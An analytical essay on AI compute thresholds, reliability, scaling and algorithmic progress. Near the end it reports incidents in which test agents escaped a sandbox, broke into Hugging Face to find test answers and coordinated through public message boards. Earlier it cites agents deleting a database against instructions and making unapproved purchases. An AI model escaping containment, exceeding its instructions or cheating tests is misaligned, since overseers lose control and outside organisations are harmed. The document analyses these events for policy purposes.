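Whisper, OpenAI's speech-transcription model, sometimes writes down sentences that nobody spoke. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) found that this happens more to people who pause for longer, as people with the language disorder aphasia often do. They ran more than 13,000 clips from an archive of aphasia research through the model. Roughly 1 per cent of the transcripts contained whole invented phrases or sentences, and 38 per cent of those inventions were harmful, for example by describing violence or making up facts about someone. In one example from Koenecke (2024), a speaker says that a boy was going to take an umbrella, and the transcript adds a "terror knife" and several killings.

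People trust Whisper because it is usually right. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) says it transcribes speech extremely well, but finds that it still produces text from recordings that contain no speech. A reader who sees only the transcript can't easily tell an invented sentence from a real one. Other developers have trained newer transcribers on Whisper's output, so the fault may also spread. It is unknown how many people have relied on a false transcript.

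The largest versions have about 1.55 billion parameters. Even if OpenAI had trained one on as many tokens as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, which is very unlikely, training would have taken about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP by the standard formula, roughly a seventieth of the European threshold.

Whisper also offers evidence on scale because it comes in several sizes. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) tested two of them on recordings without speech. The small version invented text for 73 per cent of the recordings and the much larger large-v3 for 87 per cent. Adjusting the models' internal signals as they ran cut the rates to 14 and 27 per cent, with only a small loss of accuracy on real speech. The adjustment changed these rates far more than the difference in size did.

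A transcriber's design also affects how often it invents text. On a collection of city noises, *Calm-Whisper* (2025) measured a rate of 99.97 per cent for Whisper large-v3 and 13.52 per cent for a transcriber built on a different principle. The first figure sounds worse than it is, because Whisper transcribed more than half of the recordings as just "so", and only 8.5 per cent of its inventions were longer than five tokens. Both tests show that a larger model can be worse at recognising that nobody is speaking, but they don't show that larger transcribers are worse overall.

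### More accuracy and more reliance

Heim and Koessler count heavier reliance on capable general-purpose models as a source of risk. They acknowledge in a footnote that such models also tend to be more accurate and more robust, which reduces the risk from failures. They write that it is "currently impossible to say" which effect is larger, because data are lacking.

A simple formula makes the disagreement clearer. The expected harm from a system's failures is

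H = U × f × m × d

where U is the number of times people use the system, f is the share of uses in which it fails, m is the share of failures that nobody catches, and d is the average damage each uncaught failure does.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to draft 1,000 letters to patients, and 5 per cent contain a serious error. The doctors know the model is poor, so they read its drafts carefully and miss only one error in five. Of the 50 errors, 10 reach patients. The hospital then buys a better model that makes errors in only 1 per cent of letters, and uses it for 10,000 of them. The doctors have grown used to good drafts and now miss four errors in five. Of the 100 errors, 80 reach patients. The new model therefore does eight times as much harm as the old one, although its error rate is only a fifth as high.

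The result would reverse if the hospital only doubled its use and the doctors missed two errors in five, because 8 errors would reach patients instead of 10. Training compute might help predict f, the failure rate. It is much less useful for predicting how widely people use the model or how carefully they check it, and standard benchmarks don't measure either one.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic survey of over 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most frequent concern about AI. This is some evidence that people are aware that AI can be unreliable, but people who worry about errors in general may still fail to check a particular answer that looks right.

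### Failure rates in larger language models

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in Nature in 2024 by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, was an early warning that scale might not make failures easier to manage. It compared smaller and larger models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The larger models got more answers right, but the newer models tended to give a plausible wrong answer where earlier ones had often avoided the question. People asked to check the answers often accepted the errors. In terms of the formula, the problem included both the failure rate on questions the models attempted and a possible rise in the share of failures that went uncaught. Those models are now old, and developers have since changed their training methods, so the result is best read as a finding about earlier models.

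In a more recent study, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents. The work comes from prominent critics of unreliable AI, including Narayanan, but it is careful and its findings don't all favour the critics. One set of tasks involved web research and work with files. The other simulated airline customer service, in which an agent might change a booking or issue a refund. The researchers ran each task five times. They also reworded instructions, introduced tool faults, changed data formats and asked the agents to rate their confidence in their own work.

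Agents with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in reliability, as one of the study's twelve measures shows. If an agent succeeds at a task in a fraction p of its attempts, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², and its score is the average over all tasks. Two agents that are both right 90 per cent of the time can therefore score differently. If the first always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth, p is 1 or 0 for every task and its score is 1. If the second has a 90 per cent chance of success at every task, its score is (1.8 − 1)², or 0.64. Users of the first agent can learn to do the tenth task themselves, but users of the second cannot predict when it will fail, and its chance of getting the same task right five times in a row is only about 59 per cent.

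Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose a good deal over 24 months of releases, while overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate in customer service and barely visible in the research tasks. Agents that could solve a problem often did not solve it every time, and many still did worse when the instructions were reworded.

Larger models did better on some parts of reliability but not on others. They were generally better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence more closely matched how often they were right. They were also more robust and broke fewer rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity. But smaller models were often equally or more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between attempts.

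Part of that result may come from how consistency is scored. The formula gives a perfect score to an agent that fails every time, so a weak model can score well by failing consistently. Consistency is still worth measuring, since predictable failure is easier to plan for, but a high score earned this way is little reason to prefer the weaker model.

The study is also limited to two kinds of task, with one software set-up for each, and the way it combines its measures into a single score is partly a matter of choice. It discarded 24 of the 50 airline tasks because they contained errors. Nearly all the agents looked safer and more predictable on the remaining tasks than on the full set, so faulty tests can make AI seem less reliable than it is. Because the study sorts models by capability, size and release date rather than by training compute, it doesn't show how much a tenfold increase in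 training compute improves reliability.

### The gap between 50 and 80 per cent success

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of tasks a model can handle by how long they take a skilled person. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80 per cent horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate. In METR's original measurements from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 per cent horizon of about 59 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of about 15 minutes.

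METR fits a curve to each model's results. For a model with a gap of this size, the curve is close to

p = 1 / (1 + t/h)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and h is the 50 per cent horizon. When t is a quarter of h, p is 0.8. A success rate of 99 per cent requires t to be h/99, which for Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be about 36 seconds. That last figure is an extrapolation, and METR's tasks are not clean enough to test it. But it gives an idea of how much an impressive headline horizon might shrink in a job where one failure in a hundred is too many.

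The gap between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons doesn't by itself prove that capability is growing faster than reliability. In the 2025 data the two horizons had grown at about the same rate, so newer models were also more reliable on tasks of any given length. Two later models provide better evidence. On the tasks METR was using in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, against 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but its 80 per cent horizon was slightly shorter, at 27 minutes against 32. The margins of error are wide, but the comparison shows that a model with a longer 50 per cent horizon isn't necessarily more reliable on half-hour tasks.

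People also change the tasks they give to new models. If they assign longer tasks as models' horizons grow, a model can improve on every fixed test while its users see as many failures as before. This is one reason workplace experience and benchmark progress can seem to contradict each other.

### Invented citations and other chatbot errors

People also act on errors made by the largest chatbots. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers filed a brief that cited six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and accepted its answer that it was. The judge imposed a $5,000 fine. The case was widely reported, yet lawyers and people representing themselves kept filing invented citations. A database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 such cases by the end of 2025.

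These failures came from systems trained with many orders of magnitude more compute than the Epic model, and the users included professionals with a duty to check their sources. A rise in the number of cases could mean that chatbots had become less accurate, but it could equally mean that more people were using them or that judges had learned what to look for. The share of citations that were invented might have fallen throughout.

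Courts are also unusually good at catching such errors, because an opponent has an incentive to look up each citation. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine at home has no opponent to check the answer. A difference in the number of known errors between the two settings would therefore reflect who was checking more than which advice was worse.

Errors can do more damage when software acts by itself. Rabanser and colleagues mention Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's approval. They argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten may help someone who reviews its work, but be unacceptable if nobody does.

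### Data on use and failure

No compute cutoff separates reliable systems from unreliable ones. Epic's first model was much more reliable in some hospitals than in others, though its training compute was the same in all of them, and its successor improved without a large increase in compute. Chatbots trained with far more compute still invent court decisions, so a threshold set anywhere between Epic's first model and these chatbots would leave unreliable systems on both sides.

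Among general-purpose models, though, more compute may well mean fewer errors on a given task, as the results on calibration and rule-breaking suggest. Researchers don't yet know how large the effect is or whether heavier reliance on the models cancels it out. To find out, they would need three kinds of data that hardly anyone now publishes together.

Testing whether failure rates depend on training compute would require running models from the same family repeatedly on the same tasks and knowing how much compute was used to train each one. The five-attempt method that Rabanser and colleagues used would work for this if developers disclosed the compute figures.

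They would also need to know how often people use each system, since an error count alone can't give an error rate. For face recognition, that means the number of searches, how many led to an arrest and how many of those arrests were mistaken. For chatbots, it means the number of legal or medical questions people ask. Police departments and AI companies already hold much of this information.

Uncaught errors are the hardest to measure because nobody has reported them. The practical method is to audit a random sample. A hospital that had kept its recordings could compare 1,000 machine transcripts with them, then check how many of the errors staff had corrected. For sepsis alarms, the study would have to include patients who never triggered an alert and track their outcomes. Even the large 2026 study of Epic's model was not designed to show whether the alarm saved lives.

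## Whether training compute still predicts capability

Defenders of compute thresholds need training compute to predict a system's capability, not its reliability. The prediction must be good enough that a dangerous new ability will rarely appear first in a model below the threshold. Compute predicts capability fairly well among models that share the same methods and date from about the same time, but badly across models from different years, which is a problem for a threshold fixed by statute.

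### What scaling laws can and cannot predict

A common form of the scaling laws that link training compute to loss is

L = E + a / C^b

where L is the loss, C is training compute, E is the error that no amount of training removes, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from earlier training runs. If b were 0.05, for example, ten times as much compute would cut the removable part of the loss by about 11 per cent, and the next tenfold increase would cut what was left by another 11 per cent. The gains shrink but they are regular, so a developer can predict the loss of a very expensive model from a series of cheap ones.

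The formula doesn't predict what the model will be able to do. Hooker points out that researchers have shown scaling laws to hold only for pre-training loss, and that results on practical tasks are much less consistent. Code generation has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but some other abilities improve erratically or appear suddenly. Many published laws are also based on fewer than 100 models, because each data point requires training a model. Policymakers want forecasts well beyond the range of those data, where small errors grow.

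Averaging over many tests gives a steadier relationship. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on it and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Capability on this scale rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × ln C + q

Here k is how much capability extra compute adds, and q is the quality of the methods and data. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models within a family differ in size but were trained the same way. Their estimates averaged 0.168, which means that ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of capability, or a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

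Among leading models, q rose by about 0.30 a year, so roughly 16 months of better methods and data raise capability about as much as a tenfold increase in compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, says that the training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. By the formula, that growth adds 0.27 units a year. Compute has therefore contributed about as much to progress at the frontier as better methods and data have, but a compute threshold measures only compute.

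A single scale also hides specialisation. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall score predicted, and worse on one that involves images. A lawmaker worried about pathogens cares about one skill, which a model's general capability predicts only roughly.

### Small models and DeepSeek-V3

Hooker's main evidence against the thresholds in 2024 came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. The average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 38.59 to 77.15 per cent in two years. Small models also beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B despite having 4.5 per cent as many parameters.

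Comparing models by parameter count exaggerates the problem for compute thresholds, because training compute depends on both the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D), by the formula C = 6 × N × D. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Falcon 180B's developer used 3.5 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Llama had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but about a fifth of its training compute. Small models improved partly because developers trained them for longer, and a compute threshold counts that extra training. Still, Llama was the better model, and a fivefold reduction in compute is large for the seven months between the two releases.

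DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a better example because its training compute really was low. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's training compute was a third of the European threshold and less than a tenth of that used for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat the Llama model on most benchmarks. The European presumption of systemic risk therefore applied only to the weaker model.

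The figure for DeepSeek-V3 leaves out some compute that European law might count, such as that used to generate training data with DeepSeek-R1, but the total would have to triple to reach the European threshold. The Commission could still designate the model even if it falls below the threshold. The American states have no such power, and their threshold is thirty times DeepSeek-V3's compute.

### How a fixed threshold ages

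Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute buys. Suppose it improves by a factor of r each year. After t years, the compute needed for a given capability has fallen by a factor of rᵗ, so a capability that once cost 10²⁶ FLOP costs 10²⁵ when rᵗ = 10, or after

t = ln 10 / ln r

years. At r = 3 this takes 2.1 years, and at r = 6 it takes 1.3.

Nobody knows r at all precisely. The usual figure of about 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8.4 months. It covers only pre-training, and its data end in 2023. Ho and colleagues' later estimate is 6. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 and included gains from post-training, the stages that follow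 pre-training. It found a rate of 16 or 60, depending on how one averages the results for different levels of capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these studies, and its author, who contributed to some of them, guesses 10.

| Source | Yearly gain (r) | Stated uncertainty | Years for a cost of 10²⁶ to fall to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | About 3 | 1.5 to 64 (95%, as Epoch AI reports it with updated data) | 2.1 |
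| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1 to 50 | 1.3 |
| Epoch AI, author's guess | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) | 1.0 |
| MIRI, median | 16 | Expects about 20 for the next year, 2 to 200 (80%) | 0.8 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | As above | 0.6 |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates into a rate of about 2.5, but it mainly covers the compute needed to run a model.

The ranges matter more than the central figures. The fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would take almost six years at a rate of 1.5 a year, but less than seven months at a rate of 64. A legislature could leave a threshold unchanged for a whole term at the slower rate, while at the faster rate the threshold would be out of date before most bills pass.

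The estimates are so uncertain mainly because there are few models to compare, and developers often don't disclose how much compute they used. One common method is to pick a level of capability and measure how fast the least compute used to reach it has fallen. Epoch AI gives an example of how badly this can go wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, this means the compute needed falls by a factor of five every month, or more than 200 million every year.

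The result from Ho and colleagues' statistical model depends heavily on k, and their three Llama families imply yearly gains of 4, 5 and 20. If added compute raises capability only a little, the model attributes more of the observed progress to better methods. All these studies also rely on benchmarks, and developers may have raised benchmark scores faster than they have improved models in other ways.

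The highest rates look doubtful over longer periods. Suppose a dangerous ability required 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2023, when the American order introduced that figure. If the compute required fell by a factor of 3 each year, the ability would require 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP three years later. At a rate of 6 it would require 4.6 × 10²³, and at a rate of 60, 4.6 × 10²⁰. OpenAI's GPT-2 used about twice that last amount in 2019, according to figures in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. It seems very unlikely that anyone could now train a model beyond the 2023 frontier with half the compute of GPT-2, so a rate of 60 probably can't last for years. But even at a rate of 3, the compute required would by now have fallen below the European threshold.

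How quickly a compute threshold becomes outdated may also depend on how much compute a developer has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes that help large training runs most: the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. In its experiments, as Epoch AI reports them, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

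If that pattern holds, a group with little compute gets only a small part of the gain, which helps the defenders of compute thresholds. But the evidence is limited. The largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, eight orders of magnitude below the American threshold. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Better data would explain this more easily than changes that work only at larger scale.

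### Post-training and inference compute

Since late 2024, developers have used post-training to produce "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that, on science and mathematics benchmarks, this post-training improved the early reasoning models about as much as ten times more training compute would have. The European and American thresholds also differ by a factor of ten.

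The European recital and the American state laws count post-training compute. But an operation in post-training can add far more capability than one in pre-training, so two models with the same total compute can differ greatly in capability depending on how their developers divided it between the two stages.

OpenAI's recent models are the clearest case of capability rising without more training compute. Each GPT model had taken roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before, according to Transformer, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* concludes that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training. GPT-5 is still much the better model, scoring 2.65 to GPT-4.5's 2.09 on Ho and colleagues' scale, a gap as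 large as a typical year of progress at the frontier.

In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow puts GPT-4.5's pre-training compute at ten times GPT-4's. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have used about 2 × 10²⁶, which is above the American threshold. If GPT-5 used less than half as much as GPT-4.5, the state laws' definition would perversely include GPT-4.5 but exclude its stronger successor.

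None of this shows that extra pre-training has stopped working. The same blog post uses Meta's eight Llama 3 language models, released within eight months and ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how much a given increase in compute should improve benchmark scores. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as that relationship predicted. Developers had found ways to get the same improvement with less compute. They will presumably go back to larger runs once those gains run out, which is why Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released a GPT-6 model, but no public estimate of training compute exists for it or for the other closed frontier models of 2026, so outsiders can't yet say whether the old relationship has returned.

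Inference compute weakens the link further, because it can improve a finished model's results without adding anything to its training total. The simplest method is to let the model try a problem many times and keep the best answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that solves a problem one time in ten would have an 88 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. Repeated attempts help only if someone can recognise the right answer, which is easy for code that either runs or doesn't, and much harder for a laboratory procedure that would take weeks to test. Longer reasoning and access to search tools can also add capability after training. Hooker cites an estimate that a group of such techniques gives gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times the original training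 compute.

A regulator can partly allow for this by testing a model with a large inference budget and good tools, but only if the model has crossed the threshold.

### Where new abilities appear first

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of this, because a threshold has to catch only the first models with a dangerous ability. The rates in the table measure how quickly others match a capability that one developer has already reached, and they are little help in predicting who will reach the next one.

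So far, the most capable models have mostly come from the developers with the most compute. The top ten on Ho and colleagues' scale in late 2025 included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, all of which have enormous computing resources. GPT-5 is only a partial exception, because Epoch AI's comparison with GPT-4.5 covers just the final training run. Epoch thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A company's total compute may therefore be a better predictor of which companies will lead than the compute used to train any single model, which favours proposals to regulate the developer.

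Some of the gains that need the least compute also depend on an existing model that took far more compute to train. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance for about 3 per cent of its training compute. Distillation can quickly reduce the compute needed for a dangerous ability, but usually only after someone has trained the larger model, which a well-placed threshold would have covered.

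This gives only a short warning. The best open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) trail the frontier by about four months on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which uses the same method as Ho and colleagues. Some of them also took a great deal of compute to train, so models that run on a home computer are a better guide to low-compute models. The best open models that fit on a consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the frontier, according to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

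If testers discover in January that a model above the threshold can guide a novice through making a pathogen, open-weight models might be able to do the same by May, and a model running on a desktop computer by the following January. In that time a government could tighten the screening of DNA orders or prepare hospitals, but regulating only the models above the threshold could not stop the ability from spreading.

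The reply is also weaker for harms that don't require a new ability. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examined more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to reach one fixed benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year. It then estimated the computing power needed for several kinds of fraud and disinformation, and concluded that consumer hardware could handle nearly all of them. Puri admits that nobody has fully proved that small models, which he defines as those below 30 billion parameters, are good enough for these uses. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the European threshold.

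By Puri's own figures, lowering the compute limits enough to block such misuse would do more harm than good, because the ordinary business and scientific tasks he measured needed more computing power than the harmful ones. His evidence is a good argument for other defences against fraud, but a weaker one against using compute thresholds to screen for new catastrophic abilities.

### How many models each threshold will cover

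More and more new models exceed a fixed compute threshold, even as older capabilities become achievable below it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, an April 2025 forecast by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimates how fast the number of models above the threshold will grow. Kumar and Manning projected that the total compute available for AI would grow about fourfold a year, and divided it among training runs of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts of how many such models will have been released by the end of each year, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

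| Training compute | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

These counts don't measure how many models the laws will regulate. They include Chinese models that nobody offers in Europe or America and video generators that may not qualify as general-purpose, and they leave out versions that other companies modify. Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their intervals. This is only mildly reassuring, because they built the forecast with data from the same years. They also made it before OpenAI released GPT-5, which got better results from a smaller training run. If more developers do the same, the true numbers will be lower.

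Dean Ball's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in Hyperdimensional in spring 2024, describes a dilemma for regulators. Compute costs money, so developers try to use less of it even without a legal incentive. Ball argued that if a government keeps raising its threshold to match the frontier, the law will cover only the largest companies, while smaller ones soon reach the same capability with less compute. He also argued that if the threshold stays fixed, much of the industry will eventually exceed it.

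Raising the threshold is the better choice for a first filter because it keeps attention on the models most likely to have abilities nobody has seen before. GovAI's forecast suggests that the workload would be manageable, with a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028 above a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far. Models with older dangerous abilities would fall below the threshold, as they do under any moving threshold, but a regulator that had examined the earlier models would at least know what to expect.

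### Measurements that would settle the question

The most useful figure for judging a compute threshold would be the share of dangerous abilities that first appear in models below it. General benchmarks can't show whether the threshold works as a filter. For each ability, such as giving a novice real help with a pathogen, researchers would record the training compute of the first model to pass an agreed test. If nearly all of these models were above the threshold, its defenders would be right that it works, even if hundreds of smaller models passed the same tests later. If a third of them were below it, the threshold would be missing too many of the models it is mainly meant to catch.

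Repeating each test on cheaper models every few months would show how quickly the tested ability spreads, which could be much faster or slower than the average for all abilities. Testers would need to run every model at several inference budgets, since a model that fails on its first attempt may pass on its hundredth. Developers would also have to report pre-training and post-training compute separately, because otherwise a model like GPT-5 would look like an inexplicable exception to the link between compute and capability.

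Controlled experiments could measure efficiency more directly. Researchers would train models with the methods of, say, 2022 and 2026 on the same amounts of compute, going well beyond the 10¹⁸ FLOP of the existing study. At Heim and Koessler's prices, runs of 10²³ FLOP would cost tens of thousands of dollars each, which a government institute could afford. Compute figures for commercial models are harder to get because companies keep them secret. But the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training compute and share the documents with the Commission on request, so the Commission could compare the figures with test results without publishing either.

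## Whether the thresholds still target hypothetical models and risks

Even a compute threshold that predicted capability well would be hard to defend if no model reached it or if the dangers it was meant to address were imaginary. In 2024 critics often made both objections together. They were right then that no model reached the thresholds, but that is no longer true. The objection that the dangers are imaginary is now much weaker for cyberattacks but still has some support for biological weapons.

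### Models above 10²⁶

In July 2024, Hooker wrote that no deployed model met the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations and that only a handful would meet the European one. She concluded that the thresholds were precautionary, because governments were acting on a belief that future amounts of compute would bring new dangers rather than auditing the models people used. She added that some risks, such as toxic text and leaks of private training data, do grow with scale but already appear in models far below either threshold.

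Her claim about 10²⁶ remained true for about seven months. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that its successor, Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶. These are outside estimates, but the Grok-3 figure would have to be more than four times too high for the model to fall below the threshold.

President Trump revoked the American order a month before Grok-3 came out, so no model released while the order was in force is known to have reached its general threshold. Some state laws use the same threshold, but when California's took effect in January 2026, models above 10²⁶ had been on the market for almost a year. Critics can still make the separate objection that these laws leave out nearly every AI system in use, since most fall below the threshold.

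### Cyberattacks by AI agents

In August 2024, eight Californian members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom about SB 1047 and called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", according to Mission Local. The word could mean that no model had the feared abilities, that those abilities had never been used against anyone, or that no such use had been a catastrophe. For cyberattacks, models now have the feared abilities and those abilities have been used against people, but no such attack has been a catastrophe.

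On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's own safety framework. OpenAI limited access to the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The label alone would be weak evidence, because a company can gain from advertising how powerful its product is, but the UK's AI Security Institute has also tested the model. With OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, a pre-release version attacked simulated targets outside its assignment through software those targets relied on. It completed the attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's report.

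By then a real intrusion had already taken place. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with their usual safety filters switched off. Agents built on the models escaped a test environment that was meant to be cut off from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to break into another company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had traced it to its own test.

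METR later found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 separate actions, though the attack did not affect its customers' other models and datasets.

Other cases soon came to light. Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the live systems of outside organisations. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misconfiguration that left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. Four security researchers found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had used DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, as a notice board between 11 May and 2 July. According to ABC Color's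 *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026), the researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents.

The Hugging Face intrusion was both an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes both kinds of event, but the intrusion fell far short of the required scale. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, told Mission Local that the people who had called such risks science fiction "were wrong". The incident supports his view that these kinds of events can happen, but it doesn't show that a disaster on the statute's scale is likely. Two of the members of Congress who opposed the bill, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they did not regret doing so. Khanna's reason was that the federal government should do the regulating, which is a separate question from whether the danger is real.

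### Biological weapons

The critics have better evidence here. Hong and colleagues tested mid-2025 AI models in a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices. Of those with AI help, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it, or roughly four people against five if the groups were about equal in size. A model's good answers to written biology questions evidently don't translate directly into success for novices in the laboratory.

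But so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. If AI had doubled the success rate, about ten people would have finished with AI and about five without it, a gap that chance alone produces fairly often in groups of this size. The models were also a year older than those involved in the 2026 incidents, and no one appears to have published a comparable trial of newer models.

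Anthropic's June 2026 assessment of its Mythos 5 model also partly supports the critics. The company judged that the model had not reached its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons, but warned that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Hong and colleagues studied novices, and Anthropic's threshold concerns novel weapons, so neither result rules out serious help for a skilled group that wants to make a known pathogen.

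Negative results of this kind are weak grounds for abolishing a threshold meant to select models for testing. Under the rising threshold that Transformer proposed, a negative result is a reason to test larger models next. Such results do count against treating a model above 10²⁶ as a biological danger before testing it.

### The incidents as failures of reliability

A reliability-focused critic can accept this whole account and still object to how defenders of thresholds use it. The agents did things nobody had asked them to do, in test environments that their developers wrongly believed were secure. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the agents went to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". The developers, though experts, had overtrusted both their models and their containment. Henna Virkkunen, the European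 commissioner responsible for digital policy, has said that companies sometimes don't seem to know what their own agents are doing, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

These critics' older arguments fit the incidents well. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that safety is not a property of a model could explain why the danger depended so heavily on missing filters and faulty containment. Under Khlaaf and Myers West's engineering approach, a developer using an isolated test environment would have to know how often a model that tries to leave succeeds. Anthropic's three incidents in 140,000 runs don't give that rate, because in most runs the model may not have tried or may have had no connection to use.

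But the intrusion also differs from the failures these critics usually discuss, such as a sepsis alarm that does harm because it works poorly. The agents did harm because they were skilled, and a less capable model with the same tendency to exceed its instructions would probably have failed to break in.

Suppose two models each exceed their instructions and attempt a break-in in one run out of 1,000. Over 100,000 runs, each makes 100 attempts. If the weaker model succeeds in 1% of attempts and the stronger one in half, the weaker model causes one break-in and the stronger one 50. To cause only one, the stronger model would have to exceed its instructions in one run out of 50,000. More capable models therefore have to be more reliable to keep harm equally low, so a regulator concerned only with reliability would still have good reason to examine the most capable models first.

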